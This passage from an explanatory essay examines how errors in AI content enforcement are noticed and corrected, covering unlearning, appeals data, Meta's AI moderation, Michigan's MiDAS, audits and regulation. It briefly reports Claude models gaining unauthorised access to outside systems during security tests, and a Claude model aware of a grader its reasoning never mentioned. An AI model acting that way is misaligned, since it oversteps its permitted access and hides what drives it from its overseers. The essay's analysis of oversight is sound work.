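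The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the wrong records, or with corrected labels. This requires the old training data, a list of the wrong records and a copy of the model saved before it learned from them. Retraining a small classifier may take hours, but retraining a large chatbot is expensive, so a company will often prefer to train the existing model a little further on corrected examples. This can fix the cases the examples cover but may leave related problems, such as a chatbot that has become reluctant to discuss doses in general.

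Machine unlearning methods try to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain records, with less computation than full retraining. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into separate parts, training one model on each, and combining their predictions by vote. To remove one record, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it. With 20 parts, this takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain them all.

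However, this method is much less useful for enforcement errors, because they tend to come in groups. If the health company had divided its data at random into 20 parts, each part would have contained about 22 of the 432 mislabelled leaflet quotations, and the company would have had to retrain all 20 models.

Other methods adjust the finished model directly, for instance by training it to do badly on the unwanted material. They need less computation, but it is hard to tell whether they have worked. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Jakub Łucki and colleagues (2024) found that training one such model on just ten unrelated examples could bring back most of the dangerous knowledge it had apparently lost. They were studying deliberate attacks, and nobody would deliberately make a classifier flag leaflets again. But ordinary updates also involve further training,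 so an error that seems to have gone could return.

Unlearning also requires a record to remove. The health company's chatbot learned to refuse from the classifier's scores and may never have seen a mislabelled leaflet quotation. The company would have to go back to a copy of the chatbot saved before that training and repeat the training with a corrected classifier.

Some designs avoid much of this by keeping verdicts outside the model. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system called CaseLaw, which turns each post into a structured description, finds similar cases in a library of labelled precedents, and takes a vote of their labels. When the policy changes, staff edit the library without changing the models. With such a library, the health company could relabel its 432 leaflet quotations in an afternoon, and the next quotation would get the right verdict.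 In the best category of one dataset, up to 86.8 per cent of CaseLaw's flags were correct and it caught up to 90.1 per cent of violations. Editing the library would not help if the description were wrong, for example if it omitted that a dose came from a leaflet.

*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) uses one model to summarise a post in words and another, the policy model, to apply the policy to the summary, so a policy change requires retraining only the policy model. During development, though, the policy model's accuracy is the reward for training the summarising model, and the policy model is then retrained on the improved summaries. If the policy model's labels were wrong, the summarising model could learn to leave out the details that would have exposed the mistake, and the developers would then have to correct both models.

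### What appeals bring to light

Companies publish more about reversing decisions than about any other stage. Anthropic's counts of banned accounts concern users, so they show how human review copes as enforcement grows but don't measure how well AI systems judge other AI systems. From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The table compares these figures with Anthropic's figures for both halves of 2025.

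| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew almost eightfold, while overturned bans grew about 25-fold. Anthropic's systems may have made more mistakes per ban, or Anthropic may have reviewed appeals more generously or banned a different mix of accounts. In the first half of 2025, it listed only its usage policy as grounds for bans, and it has since added its other terms and its list of supported regions. Some of the overturned bans may also date from the previous half-year. Anthropic does not break the bans down by cause or give the share that automated systems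 decided, so the figures don't show which explanation is right.

They also leave out any errors among the about 11 million bans in early 2026 that nobody appealed. If 1 per cent of those were mistakes, that would be 110,000 wrong bans, more than twice as many as Anthropic overturned. The true share could be higher or much lower. Someone who runs a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal, but neither does a first-time user who can easily switch to another chatbot.

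Appeals take work even when the original decision took almost none. Suppose, as an invented example, that a person spends ten minutes on each appeal and works 900 hours in half a year. The 52,000 appeals of late 2025 would need about ten reviewers, and the 398,000 of early 2026 would need more than 70. If a company kept only ten reviewers, they would decide 54,000 of those 398,000 appeals and leave 344,000 waiting, over three years' work. The company could hire more people, spend less time on each appeal, or let an AI system decide some of them. Anthropic doesn't publish how many reviewers it has or how long an appeal takes, so its correction lag could be short despite the growth.

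When a classifier judges a chatbot, there may be no appeal, because the chatbot doesn't file one and a user who gets an unhelpful answer seldom knows that a classifier was involved. The user may complain about the answer instead, but the company has to trace the complaint back to the classifier before it can correct the mistake.

### Meta hands review to AI

Meta is moving much of its content review from people to large language models (LLMs). The models mostly judge what people post, so this loop is only comparable to one in which AI enforces rules on AI. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting, describes something close to the third link. The LLMs learned partly from human reviewers' decisions on appeals. They have already taken over about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, and Meta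 wants them to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026.

Decisions on appeals are good training data because a person has re-examined a disputed case. But they remain independent of the AI only while people make them. Meta (2026) promised in March that people would keep "a key role" in the most critical decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts.

Meta justifies the change by saying that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 per cent more violations. In earlier tests, they found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. If these results hold in ordinary use, fewer people will need a correction.

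Employees gave the Guardian a different account in November. They said that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove posts that break no rule (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They also said that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. One employee said that even people who know someone at Meta struggle to reach anyone who can help with a complicated case. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional and points out that users can appeal. An insider quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* thought the change had too little oversight for its speed.

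Both accounts could be true. If mistakes fall from 1,000 to 870 but each takes 15 per cent longer to correct, people spend as much time wrongly blocked in total as before. An overall improvement can also hide worse results in some languages. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 mistakes were in English and 200 in other languages. If the AI cut the English ones by 30 per cent, mistakes in other languages could rise by 55 per cent and the total would still fall by 13 per cent. Meta could resolve much of the dispute by publishing error rates by language and the time its appeals take.

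Users' complaints support the employees' but are weaker evidence. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that people who lose an account by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, received more than 750 eligible comments on its first case about a disabled account. Many said Meta's decisions seemed automatic even on appeal. These are the impressions of people who chose to write in, and the Board did not establish who or what had decided their cases.

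The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes a violation that Meta had missed. An Instagram account with over 70,000 followers had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta reviewed the posts only after an outside report, the journalist's complaint to employees she knew, and identified the threats only after a second internal escalation. The Board agreed with the ban but noted that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse.

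In October, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) opened an inquiry into how companies should use LLMs for moderation. It asked for comments on when cases should go to people, how appeals should work and how to audit the systems. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's systems. Its co-chairs had already asked for regular audits of actual performance, so that people could guide retraining (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). That request concerns the fourth stage, which an appeals system alone doesn't reach.

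The Board depends on cases reaching it. In December it took up the ban of another Instagram account, whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist leaders. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), a human reviewer had decided on the ban and the user never appealed. The Board is examining the case because Meta referred it.

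### How errors escape notice

Sudden errors are easier to notice than steady ones because they stand out against the previous week's figures. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), for example, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

Even a system with a low error rate can make many consistent errors. Meta estimates that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the content on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. People produced hundreds of billions of posts and comments that quarter, and 0.1 per cent of 100 billion is 100 million.

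Measurements of how often violating content is seen depend on who labels the content. In the same period, nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07 per cent of views to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta attributed the increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the sample.

Meta has also begun to use AI to measure how common violations are. This could let it check many more posts, but it will underestimate violations if the measuring AI misses the same ones as the enforcing AI. A smaller sample labelled by people would be more likely to reveal the error.

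### Nine years of redress in Michigan

A fraud-detection system in Michigan shows how long correction can take even when the error is large. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. It compared what claimants and employers had reported and treated many discrepancies as signs of fraud.

The system sent a questionnaire to people it had flagged for possible fraud, often through an online account that they had stopped using when their benefits ended. If they did not reply in time, it could issue a fraud finding without anyone at the agency looking at the case. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected it from wages and tax refunds. Some people learned of the finding only when the state took their money, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

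The agency stopped making fully automated findings of fraud in 2015. When it finished reviewing the old cases in 2017, it had reversed about 85 per cent of some 40,000 findings the computer had made alone. It refunded about $21 million. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court allowed the people affected to seek damages, and the state agreed to settle for $20 million. Noticing the problem and halting it took about two years, reversing the decisions took two more, and compensation took another five.

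MiDAS judged people rather than AI systems, and public accounts describe programmed rules, with no sign that the system learned from its own findings, so it was not an AI enforcement loop. Michigan therefore avoided the fourth stage, since switching off the automated findings was enough to stop the system from making more. If the state had trained a successor on those 40,000 findings before the review, about 34,000 of its examples of fraud would have been false.

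The agency also reviewed about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part, and reversed about 44 per cent of them. That rate is much lower than 85 per cent, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. It is still a very high error rate for decisions a person had handled.

### Why reviewers go along with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning (an error of omission).

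In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to alert them to events, volunteers who had it missed more of those events than volunteers who had only the instruments. Many also followed the aid's recommendations when these contradicted the instruments, which they knew to be accurate.

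A reviewer at the health company who confirmed a leaflet quotation as a violation because of the classifier's high confidence would make the first kind of error. The spoonful doses are closer to the second kind, because the classifier doesn't flag them and nobody checks them.

Improving the enforcer can make its remaining errors harder to catch. When 62 per cent of flags are wrong, a reviewer quickly learns to distrust them. If the company improves the classifier until 95 per cent are right, the reviewer will usually agree with it and may stop reading closely enough to catch the other 5 per cent. Reviewers also read less closely when they are short of time, as METR's investigators were when they deferred to their AI analysts.

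Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such problems undermine a very common safeguard. He compared the assumptions behind 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people use automated advice. His main finding is that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. They struggle to judge how good a prediction is, and they often override correct advice and follow wrong advice.

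He also thinks these policies can do harm. A promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system, and when something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the employee who approved the decision instead of on the people who bought or built the system. Green wants agencies to show, before they use a system, that it is suitable and that the people overseeing it can do so effectively.

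This is a serious objection to a company that answers every worry about its enforcer by pointing to its reviewers, and to laws that only require a human overseer. Human judgment can still help. The reviewers at the invented health company judged every flag correctly, and Shubeli and colleagues improved a real classifier with only 200 human labels. In both cases people were labelling examples, which is easier than watching a mostly reliable system for rare mistakes.

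### When reviewers learn from the enforcer

Reviewers may also come to share an enforcer's errors after working with it long enough. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a similar process between chatbots and their users. A chatbot learns opinions from people, repeats them to other people, and then learns from what those people write. The paper proposes that this loop can entrench a false belief in a whole population, because everyone mistakes their own views, repeated back to them, for independent evidence.

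In their mathematical model, one AI system and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement in every round and combines it with the AI's current estimate. The AI has no measurements that could override this process, and it combines the people's estimates. The weight that it gives each person's stated confidence is *λ*₁, and the weight that each person gives the AI's is *λ*₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group settles on a false value if

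(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

and otherwise reaches the true one.

The reason is that a person's estimate goes into the AI's estimate and comes back to the same person, who counts it again as new information. This double counting multiplies the confidence already in circulation by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ every two rounds, while new measurements add only a fixed amount each round. If the multiplier is above 1, the circulating confidence eventually outweighs the measurements, and chance errors from the first few rounds become permanent.

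Suppose the health company has five reviewers. They learn what a violation looks like partly from the classifier, which in turn learns from their confirmations. If both weights are 0.4, the multiplier is 5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.8, and the reviewers' own reading eventually corrects the shared view. If both weights are 0.5, the multiplier is 1.25 and the error stays. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for the error to stay, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual opinion less weight as a group grows.

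The model is useful as a warning about one mechanism, but it is a poor guide to actual thresholds because real reviewers talk to one another and read the written rule. Some also realise that the classifier learned from them, and those who allow for this stop counting the same evidence twice.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each given an opinion from an online debating forum. In every round, the copies consulted an "authority" that they treated as an expert but that only summarised their own opinions. On all four topics tested, the group ended up close to one extreme. On one topic, opinions that began evenly balanced settled at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The copies received no new facts during the simulation, so no outside evidence could have reversed the shift.

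The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. They then checked whether the trend changed on the dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches.

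Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures suggested that variety fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know why the drops occurred.

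Sending less varied messages is also very different from sharing a false belief, and none of these users was reviewing a classifier. A company could run a simple, direct test by giving the same old cases to new reviewers and to colleagues who had worked with the enforcer for a year. It would hide the enforcer's verdicts from both groups and check whether the experienced reviewers made more of its particular mistakes. If they did, appointing more reviewers from the same team would do little to shorten the lag.

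### When fast revision wins

The best argument against the claim that AI enforcement slows correction is that it can speed up the third stage. When a company changes a rule for human moderators, it has to write new guidance, train the moderators and wait for them to adjust, and some will interpret the new wording differently from others. An AI enforcer that takes its rule as written instructions can apply a new version to the next case.

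OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) claimed that using GPT-4 to help revise moderation policies cut the revision cycle from months to hours. Policy experts write a rule and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where they disagree, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, clarify the wording and try again. The experts can therefore find ambiguities before the rule affects anyone, which also shortens the time it takes to notice a problem.

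OpenAI made the claim about a model it sells and published no timed comparison to support it. At the time, GPT-4 was better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones, according to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*. Models have improved a lot since then, and the approach has spread. Developers can revise the policy they give OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers without retraining them (OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*). OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, to update policies faster than it could retrain a classifier (Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*). Such models need more time and computing power for each case than a simple classifier.

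That cost is a reason to bring training back. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that companies with a lot of content could use GPT-4's verdicts to train a much smaller model. A company that does this can still change the rule for GPT-4 within hours, but the small model will apply the old rule until someone retrains it.

Whether quick revision makes up for slower noticing depends on how long each takes. After its bad retraining, the health company's classifier wrongly flags 1,200 leaflet quotations a month, or about 40 a day. Suppose that with human moderators, the company would take 10 days to notice such an error and 90 more to revise the rule and retrain them, resulting in 4,000 wrong flags over 100 days. With an AI enforcer that follows written instructions, suppose it would take 60 days to notice, because fewer people read the cases, and one day to revise the rule. That would result in 2,440 wrong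 flags over 61 days, fewer than with human moderators despite the later discovery.

In general, if errors occur at the same rate, the AI enforcer has the advantage when the time it saves in revision exceeds the extra time needed to notice errors and correct any models trained on its verdicts. In this example, noticing the error could take up to 99 days before the AI enforcer lost its advantage. It could take longer if the AI enforcer also made fewer mistakes per day, as Meta says its own systems do.

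Speed therefore helps most when errors come to light quickly. This happens with new scams, where victims complain and the tactics change faster than a company can retrain its moderators, and with wrongful bans of people who depend on their accounts and will appeal. Speed helps least with missed violations like the spoonful doses, which the company may not discover for years, and with refusals that users accept without complaint.

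A fast system also applies a bad revision to every case at once. If the health company's drafter tried to fix the spoonful doses by forbidding "any quantity in household measures", within an hour the enforcer would begin flagging advice to take a tablet with a glass of water. Human moderators would be slower to apply the new wording, and some would probably ask whether it was meant to cover water. The experts' labelled examples would reveal the mistake before release only if one of the examples mentioned a glass of water.

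## Keeping outside information in the loop

A company can correct an enforcer's error quickly only after someone finds it, and the enforcer's own flags are a poor place to look for violations it misses. Most proposed safeguards therefore bring in information the enforcer did not select. Each safeguard addresses a particular failure but not others.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | What it leaves uncovered |
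|---|---|---|---|
| Random human audits of unflagged cases | Missed violations stay in the record as compliant | Reviewers' time and users' privacy | Very rare violations |
| Channels for outside reports | Nobody in the company thinks to look for the problem | Sorting the complaints | Violations that users like |
| Labels showing which verdicts came from AI | Later models learn AI guesses as if people had confirmed them | Record-keeping | Human verdicts that copy the AI's |
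| Test sets never used in training | A retrained enforcer gets worse unnoticed | Expert labelling, repeated as cases change | Kinds of case missing from the test |
| Enforcers from different developers | One model's blind spot decides every case | More computing and often more false alarms | Blind spots that the models share |
| Expiry dates on automated rules | A bad rule stays in force because nobody revisits it | Regular reviews, and gaps when a good rule lapses | Models already trained under the rule |

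### An audit of 1,000 unflagged cases

In its first month, the health company's classifier left 9,220 conversations unflagged, and 100 of them broke the rule. The company doesn't know about those 100. Suppose it picks 1,000 of the unflagged conversations at random, has people read them, and finds 5 violations.

The simplest estimate is that 0.5 per cent of all unflagged conversations are violations, or about 46. But an estimate from a sample this small could easily be wrong. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in at least 95 per cent of such audits, runs from 0.16 to 1.16 per cent, or 15 to 107 missed violations. The true number is near the top of the range because the company happened to draw a sample with unusually few violations. A sample of 1,000 would contain 11 on average, and only about one in 30 such samples would contain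 5 or fewer.

The miss rate is a different figure, the share of all violations that the classifier missed. To calculate it, the company also needs the number of violations caught, which it has estimated at 300 from its reviewers' sample of flags. The estimated miss rate is 46 / (46 + 300), or 13 per cent, with a range from about 5 to 26 per cent. The true rate is 25 per cent. The uncertainty is somewhat wider than this range, because the figure of 300 also comes from a sample.

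A larger audit narrows the range, but slowly. The table assumes that the company samples cases from a very large pool, that 0.5 per cent of those cases are violations, and that each case takes three minutes to read.

| Cases read | Violations found | 95 per cent interval | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.01–2.8% | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.16–1.16% | 50 hours |
| 4,000 | 20 | 0.31–0.77% | 200 hours |
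| 16,000 | 80 | 0.40–0.62% | 800 hours |

Even if none of 1,000 checked cases were violations, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, which would mean the classifier had missed 28 violations in the month.

Auditors' mistakes matter more than usual here. If they wrongly found a violation in one of every 200 compliant conversations, they would report about 5 violations in 1,000 conversations even if there were none. A second reader can check five findings in a few minutes, so the company should always pay for this check. Missed violations are harder to correct for, since nobody rereads the other 995 conversations.

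The five cases may be more useful than the estimate. If all of them give doses in spoonfuls or half tablets, a reviewer can search the record for those words and find most of the rest in an afternoon. The company can then add the corrected cases to its training data, which it could not have done with reversed flags alone, however many it had.

The company can also audit some kinds of conversation more heavily, such as those that mention a child, if it gives every kind some chance of selection and weights the results accordingly, as in the correction for the urn model. It has to audit the conversations before it deletes them and tell users that people may read chats that no system flagged.

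### Reports from outside

Random audits are a poor way to find rare violations. If one unflagged case in 10,000 is a violation, reviewers have to read about 30,000 unflagged cases for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. People affected by a violation may notice it without any sampling, as a parent might if their child received the wrong dose.

An outsider's request for data can alone expose a gap in a developer's own search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and in July it disclosed three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR,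 staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

The enforcer had never looked at the transcripts, so better judgement would not have helped. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but Claude was reviewing the behaviour of Claude models, and it saw only what the first stage passed on. People could test the first stage by reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts it left out.

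Governments are also setting up reporting channels. In October, the US government's AI task force told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This requirement gives officials information they would otherwise lack, but a company can report only the incidents it notices. It has to learn about the others from users, researchers and the organisations affected.

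A complaints channel can also become part of the loop. If the health company used its classifier to sort incoming complaints, the classifier might file the ones about spoonfuls under "no violation". At least a random share of complaints should go straight to a person.

### Labels, tests and expiry dates

Labeling each verdict with its source is the easiest measure on the list. Of the health company's 10,000 records from the first month, 78 contain a person's verdict. Unless the records are labeled, whoever trains the next classifier may treat all 10,000 as equally reliable. Labels let them give the 78 more weight and withdraw every verdict from a version of the classifier that turns out to be faulty.

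The label should also record which version of the rule applied, whether the company picked the case at random, and whether the reviewer saw the AI's verdict before deciding. A reviewer who has seen the verdict may simply agree with it. The company still can't tell from the label whether a reviewer pasted the case into a chatbot and copied the answer.

A test set like the pharmacists' doesn't need to be large. With 300 compliant conversations, wrong flags would rise from about 15 to about 38 after the bad retraining, which is hard to miss. A random set would contain only a few spoonful doses, so the company should add those that come in through audits and complaints, and use other cases for training.

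The company should also send known violations through the live system, in case the classifier works but isn't checking everything it should. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifier protection against chemical and biological weapons. Depending on the cause, weekly test messages might have revealed the gap within days.

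The cases from audits and complaints can also show whether a second enforcer from another developer has the same blind spots as the first. Five cases are too few to tell, but a year of monthly audits might supply enough.

An expiry date ends a rule unless a person reviews recent evidence and renews it, so no rule stays in force just because nobody looked at it again. The automatability triggers that O'Keefe and Frazier propose, by contrast, would determine when a rule takes effect. Kolt and colleagues found that prominent AI governance frameworks have ways to change but don't specify what information should prompt a change. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, since nobody can list every contingency in advance. An expiry date fits that view because it forces a review without requiring anyone to predict why one will be needed.

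But if each of HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories expired after a year, its developers would have to review about 57 a week, and tired reviewers would probably renew most of them without reading them. Short expiry dates would make more sense for new rules and for those with many reversed verdicts.

### Caputo's lessons from administrative law

All these safeguards take people's time, so someone has to decide which judgments people should keep. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks for guidance in US administrative law, which covers how Congress delegates power to expert agencies. An agency knows more about its field than the legislators who created it or the judges who review its decisions. It may also drift from its purpose, for example through capture by the industry it regulates. Caputo sees the same knowledge gap and risk of drift in AI systems that help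 govern AI.

Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be extremely explicit when it delegates a major question. By analogy, Caputo would give AI systems specific and limited tasks. People might still decide matters such as the thresholds for critical risks or the military use of autonomous AI, or at least closely supervise those decisions.

Caputo's other conditions concern procedure. A court that can't judge whether an agency reached the right answer can still check that it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than a justification invented afterwards. Caputo wants AI systems to follow set procedures and give reasons. He also wants them to consider public comments and respond to them, partly because the people affected often know things the decision-maker doesn't. An accountable person might still have to approve the result.

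Caputo accepts delegation. Congress could not do its agencies' work itself, and he thinks AI may allow better government than human agencies can provide, because researchers may be able to learn more about why a model acts than about why an official does.

Caputo's conditions show how retraining the health company's classifier can amount to making a rule. The written rule allows leaflet quotations, but after the bad retraining the classifier flagged all of them, which in practice banned them without anyone's approval. Under his approach, the company could let the classifier apply the rule to each conversation, but a person would have to approve any retraining that changed how it treated a whole group of cases.

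The analogy is weaker when it comes to reasons, because a court can compare an agency's explanation with its files, while a model's written explanation may leave out what influenced it. In some training episodes, for example, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude was aware of a grader that its reasoning never mentioned. Caputo suggests using interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, alongside the written reasoning. The Anthropic case supports using interpretability research, but it is also a reason to be cautious about relying on written reasoning.

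Courts are also separate from the agencies they review, whereas an AI reviewer may share the errors of the AI it reviews. Officials can lose their jobs or be made to testify before Congress, but penalties for an AI system's decisions have to fall on the company or people who run it.

In one of his examples, Caputo thinks it might be reasonable for an AI to decide where a company spends its limited red-teaming budget, as long as it explains its choices and a person approves any huge shift. This procedure could fail if attention moves towards one area in many small steps, as it does in the urn model. The latest finds would seem to justify each step, and no single step would be large enough to need approval. Reserving a fixed share of the budget for randomly chosen tests would be a better protection.

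Caputo also notes that a known problem in an algorithm can be easier to fix than a person's habits. That is true of an enforcer that reads its rule as instructions, but much less so once other models have trained on its verdicts. He calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law doesn't fit many of AI governance's problems. Administrative law is also changing. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of the laws they administer.

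### Would competition keep enforcers independent?

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, propose that governments license private firms as regulators and require AI companies to hire one. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to settle questions of value. The government would set the required outcomes, and the private regulators would compete to find ways of achieving them, including AI tools that sample and audit a company's systems.

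Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that sets measurable outcomes. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The 5 per cent limit could catch a chatbot that had stopped quoting medicine leaflets, if the test included questions about them.

Their example for frontier models, the most capable AI systems, concerns biological weapons. The government would set a deadline for every developer to have a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm. A group of experts would license only firms whose testing justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would keep evaluating the firms and could make the requirement more specific over time.

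Because companies choose and pay their own regulators, a strict regulator could lose customers. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on the quality of the outcome, because any that failed to meet the government's target could lose its licence. They suggest, for instance, that a government could audit random samples of bank transactions to estimate how much money laundering a regulator had missed.

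That answer depends on how well the government can measure outcomes. Police and hospitals record many car accidents, regardless of who regulates the cars. No one outside the company counts the violations that a chatbot's enforcer misses, so the government would have to run audits like the health company's. Suppose violations make up 0.5 per cent of the cases one regulator passes and 1 per cent of the cases another passes. Officials would need to read about 4,700 cases from each regulator to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference with the usual statistical test. This is practical for short conversations but very expensive for long agent transcripts. If the government relied on the regulators' own enforcement records instead, the most lenient regulator might appear to have the best-behaved customers.

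Competition between private regulators also needs enough customers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. A private regulator with two of those five as customers would lose about half its income if one left. If there were only two regulators, the threat to revoke a regulator's licence would also be weak, because closing one would leave a monopoly. Hadfield and Clark recognise that the model needs several viable regulators in each field and customers who can easily switch between them. They suggest that governments might cap each regulator's market share.

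Their model does encourage variety. In an example about facial recognition, three regulators audit training data, three run statistical tests on the system's results, and one uses jury-like panels of people. These methods should share fewer mistakes than seven copies of one AI judge would. But a company normally needs only one regulator in each market, so variety across the industry doesn't give any one product a second check. A government could add one by paying a rival to re-examine a random sample of the cases each regulator passed. Rivals would then have a reason to find what the others missed, and people would have to settle the disputes.

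*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary version. Developers that opt in receive legal protection, which the private regulator can revoke, and AI agents may do much of the monitoring. If the regulator is strict, developers could opt out of regulation entirely unless the protection is valuable enough to keep them. In either version, competition mainly encourages cheaper and better tools, so the enforcers' independence has to come from public audits and a credible threat to withdraw their licence.

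### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15(4) of the AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

In the Act, "high-risk" covers certain products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI systems that serve as safety components of those products. It also covers uses listed in an annex, including many in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Checking whether a chatbot follows its developer's usage policy is not on the list. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate obligations, and Articles 14 and 15 do not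 apply to them as models.

Most enforcers trained on their own verdicts therefore fall outside Article 15(4). The health company's classifier might be an exception, because it could count as a safety component if the company's chatbot counted as a medical device that needed an outside assessment. The company might then argue that a classifier it retrains and reissues every month does not "continue to learn" under the Act. It might also argue that a training label is not an "input", since the Act defines input data as the data from which a system produces its output. The second argument seems weak, because a rule about learning systems would achieve little if it didn't cover the data they learned from.

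Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. This would help a reviewer clear a wrongly flagged leaflet quotation. But Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to read unflagged cases, so a company could provide all these controls and still never find the spoonful doses.

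Under the 2024 Act, both articles would start to apply to the listed uses on 2 August 2026 and to the regulated products on 2 August 2027. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, has later dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. On that timetable, neither article binds any provider yet.

National authorities do most of the enforcement for high-risk systems. Member states had to designate theirs by August 2025, but *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. Some systems also need an assessment by a "notified body", which must be independent of the provider. These bodies resemble Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, but they check that a system meets legal requirements before it goes on sale and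 don't compete to invent new ways of regulating it. The omnibus proposal would have the Commission's AI Office supervise systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, which could include a developer's chatbot.

### Auditors for six companies

The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House with four commitments but no deadlines. In early December they agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

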